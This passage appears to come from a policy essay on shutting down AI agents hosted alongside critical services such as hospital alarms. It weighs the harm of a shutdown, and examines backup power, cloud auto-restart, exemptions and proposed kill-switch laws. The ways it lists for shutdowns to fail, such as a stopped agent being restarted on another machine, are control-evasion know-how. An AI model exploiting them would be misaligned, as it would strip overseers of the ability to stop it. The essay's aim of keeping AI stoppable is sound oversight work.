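| Cut power to the whole hall | Both stop | The agent stops and the alarm continues in the other zone |
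| Suspend the agent's account | Both stop | Only the agent stops |

When the services run together, every action that stops the agent also stops the alarm. If the alarm gives 12 genuine warnings a day, and nurses on extra rounds would catch all but one in 20 of those patients in time, each hour without the alarm harms an average of 12/24 × 1/20, or 0.025 patients. Judging by Google's London outage of October 2026, an abrupt power cut could take about six hours to put right. The expected harm from stopping is therefore 0.15 patients, or roughly a one-in-seven chance that somebody is harmed.

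Staff cannot be sure that the agent is dangerous. It may be carrying out a clumsy but legitimate clean-up. If p is the chance that it is dangerous, H the number of patients it would then harm, and C the number harmed by stopping it, stopping is the better choice when

p × H > C, or p > C / H.

If H is 0.5, staff should wait until they are at least 30% sure, and the agent keeps deleting records while they decide.

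Separating the services lowers that threshold. Suspending the agent's account no longer affects the alarm. Even if staff had to cut power to the whole hall, switching to the second copy might take 30 seconds, which would lower C to about 0.0002 and the threshold to 0.04%. Staff could then stop the agent on a slight suspicion, and a mistake would mainly annoy a customer.

The two services may be less separate than they look, for instance if both use the same login system. The supplier can test for such links by suspending the agent's account in a drill and checking that the alarm still responds.

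### When reliability gets in the way of stopping

The backup equipment that keeps a patient alarm running in a blackout also keeps other computers in the building running, including any that people want to shut down. If a site's generators fail to start once in 100 attempts, a rate that would reassure a hospital, disconnecting the grid promptly stops the site's computers only once in 100 attempts.

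Policy is moving towards more reliable power for data centres. Ireland's terms for new connections and the American emergency orders both rely on data centres having their own generation or storage. Both measures make the grid connection less useful for overseeing AI, although neither government was considering oversight.

Critical-infrastructure status could also make it harder to oversee AI by controlling its electricity supply. If a data center is exempt from power cuts because it runs a hospital's alarm, any AI agent running in the same building is exempt too. A company might host a clinical service partly to get that protection. Giving the status to the alarm instead of the building would avoid this.

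Automatic recovery can also undo a shutdown. Cloud software restarts crashed programs and replaces failed servers, so if staff switch off the machine an agent runs on, the software may start the agent on another. Staff first have to withdraw the instruction to run the agent, and they need an up-to-date list of its copies.

Protecting an AI service from power failures need not make it much harder for people to shut down. A heatwave or a broken cable affects a particular area, but an operator can stop the service everywhere at once. A supplier can therefore build an alarm that keeps working if any one building is lost and that authorised staff can still turn off in seconds.

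An AI agent should halt when it loses contact with the people who could stop it, but an alarm service should keep running. A supplier that applied the same rule to both would either leave the agent running or shut off the alarm.

### Misuse by governments and attackers

A government with the power to switch off data centres could use it against its critics, because they also host newspapers, messaging services and opposition parties' records on the same sites. Colgan and colleagues treat the slowness of the courts as an obstacle to shutdown, but it also protects against this abuse.

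Britain is considering a related power with fewer safeguards. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes amendments that would let ministers order companies in critical sectors, including data centres and health care, to disable or remove a supplier's equipment on national security grounds. Ministers could forbid the company to discuss the order. The amendments target untrustworthy suppliers, not misbehaving AI, but a hospital that lost a service this way might not learn why, or when to expect it back.

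The AI Kill Switch Act has more checks. The department would have to report each order to Congress. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get an answer within five days, or it could go to a federal appeals court. It would still have to obey the order in the meantime, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying it.

The bill gives hospitals much less protection. The company must notify users "to the extent practicable", and only the company has a stated right of appeal. The department must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the general rules, but under the clause on emergency orders, its action only has to be proportionate to the incident. Legislators could fix this by requiring the department to check for clinical users before a shutdown, or to allow time for fallbacks to start when the danger permits.

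Any switch that works remotely would interest attackers. If they gained control of the equipment that disconnects large sites, the sudden loss of demand could disturb the grid, as the Virginia load transfers did, and any site whose generators failed would lose power. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), makes a sweeping version of this objection in its title. The title overstates the risk from the stops in the bill, because AI companies already control whether their own models run. The objection is stronger against a new switch that lets outsiders cut power to whole buildings.

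Requiring two people to approve a shutdown would make misuse harder. A breaker that works only by hand would also help, but someone would have to be on site to open it.
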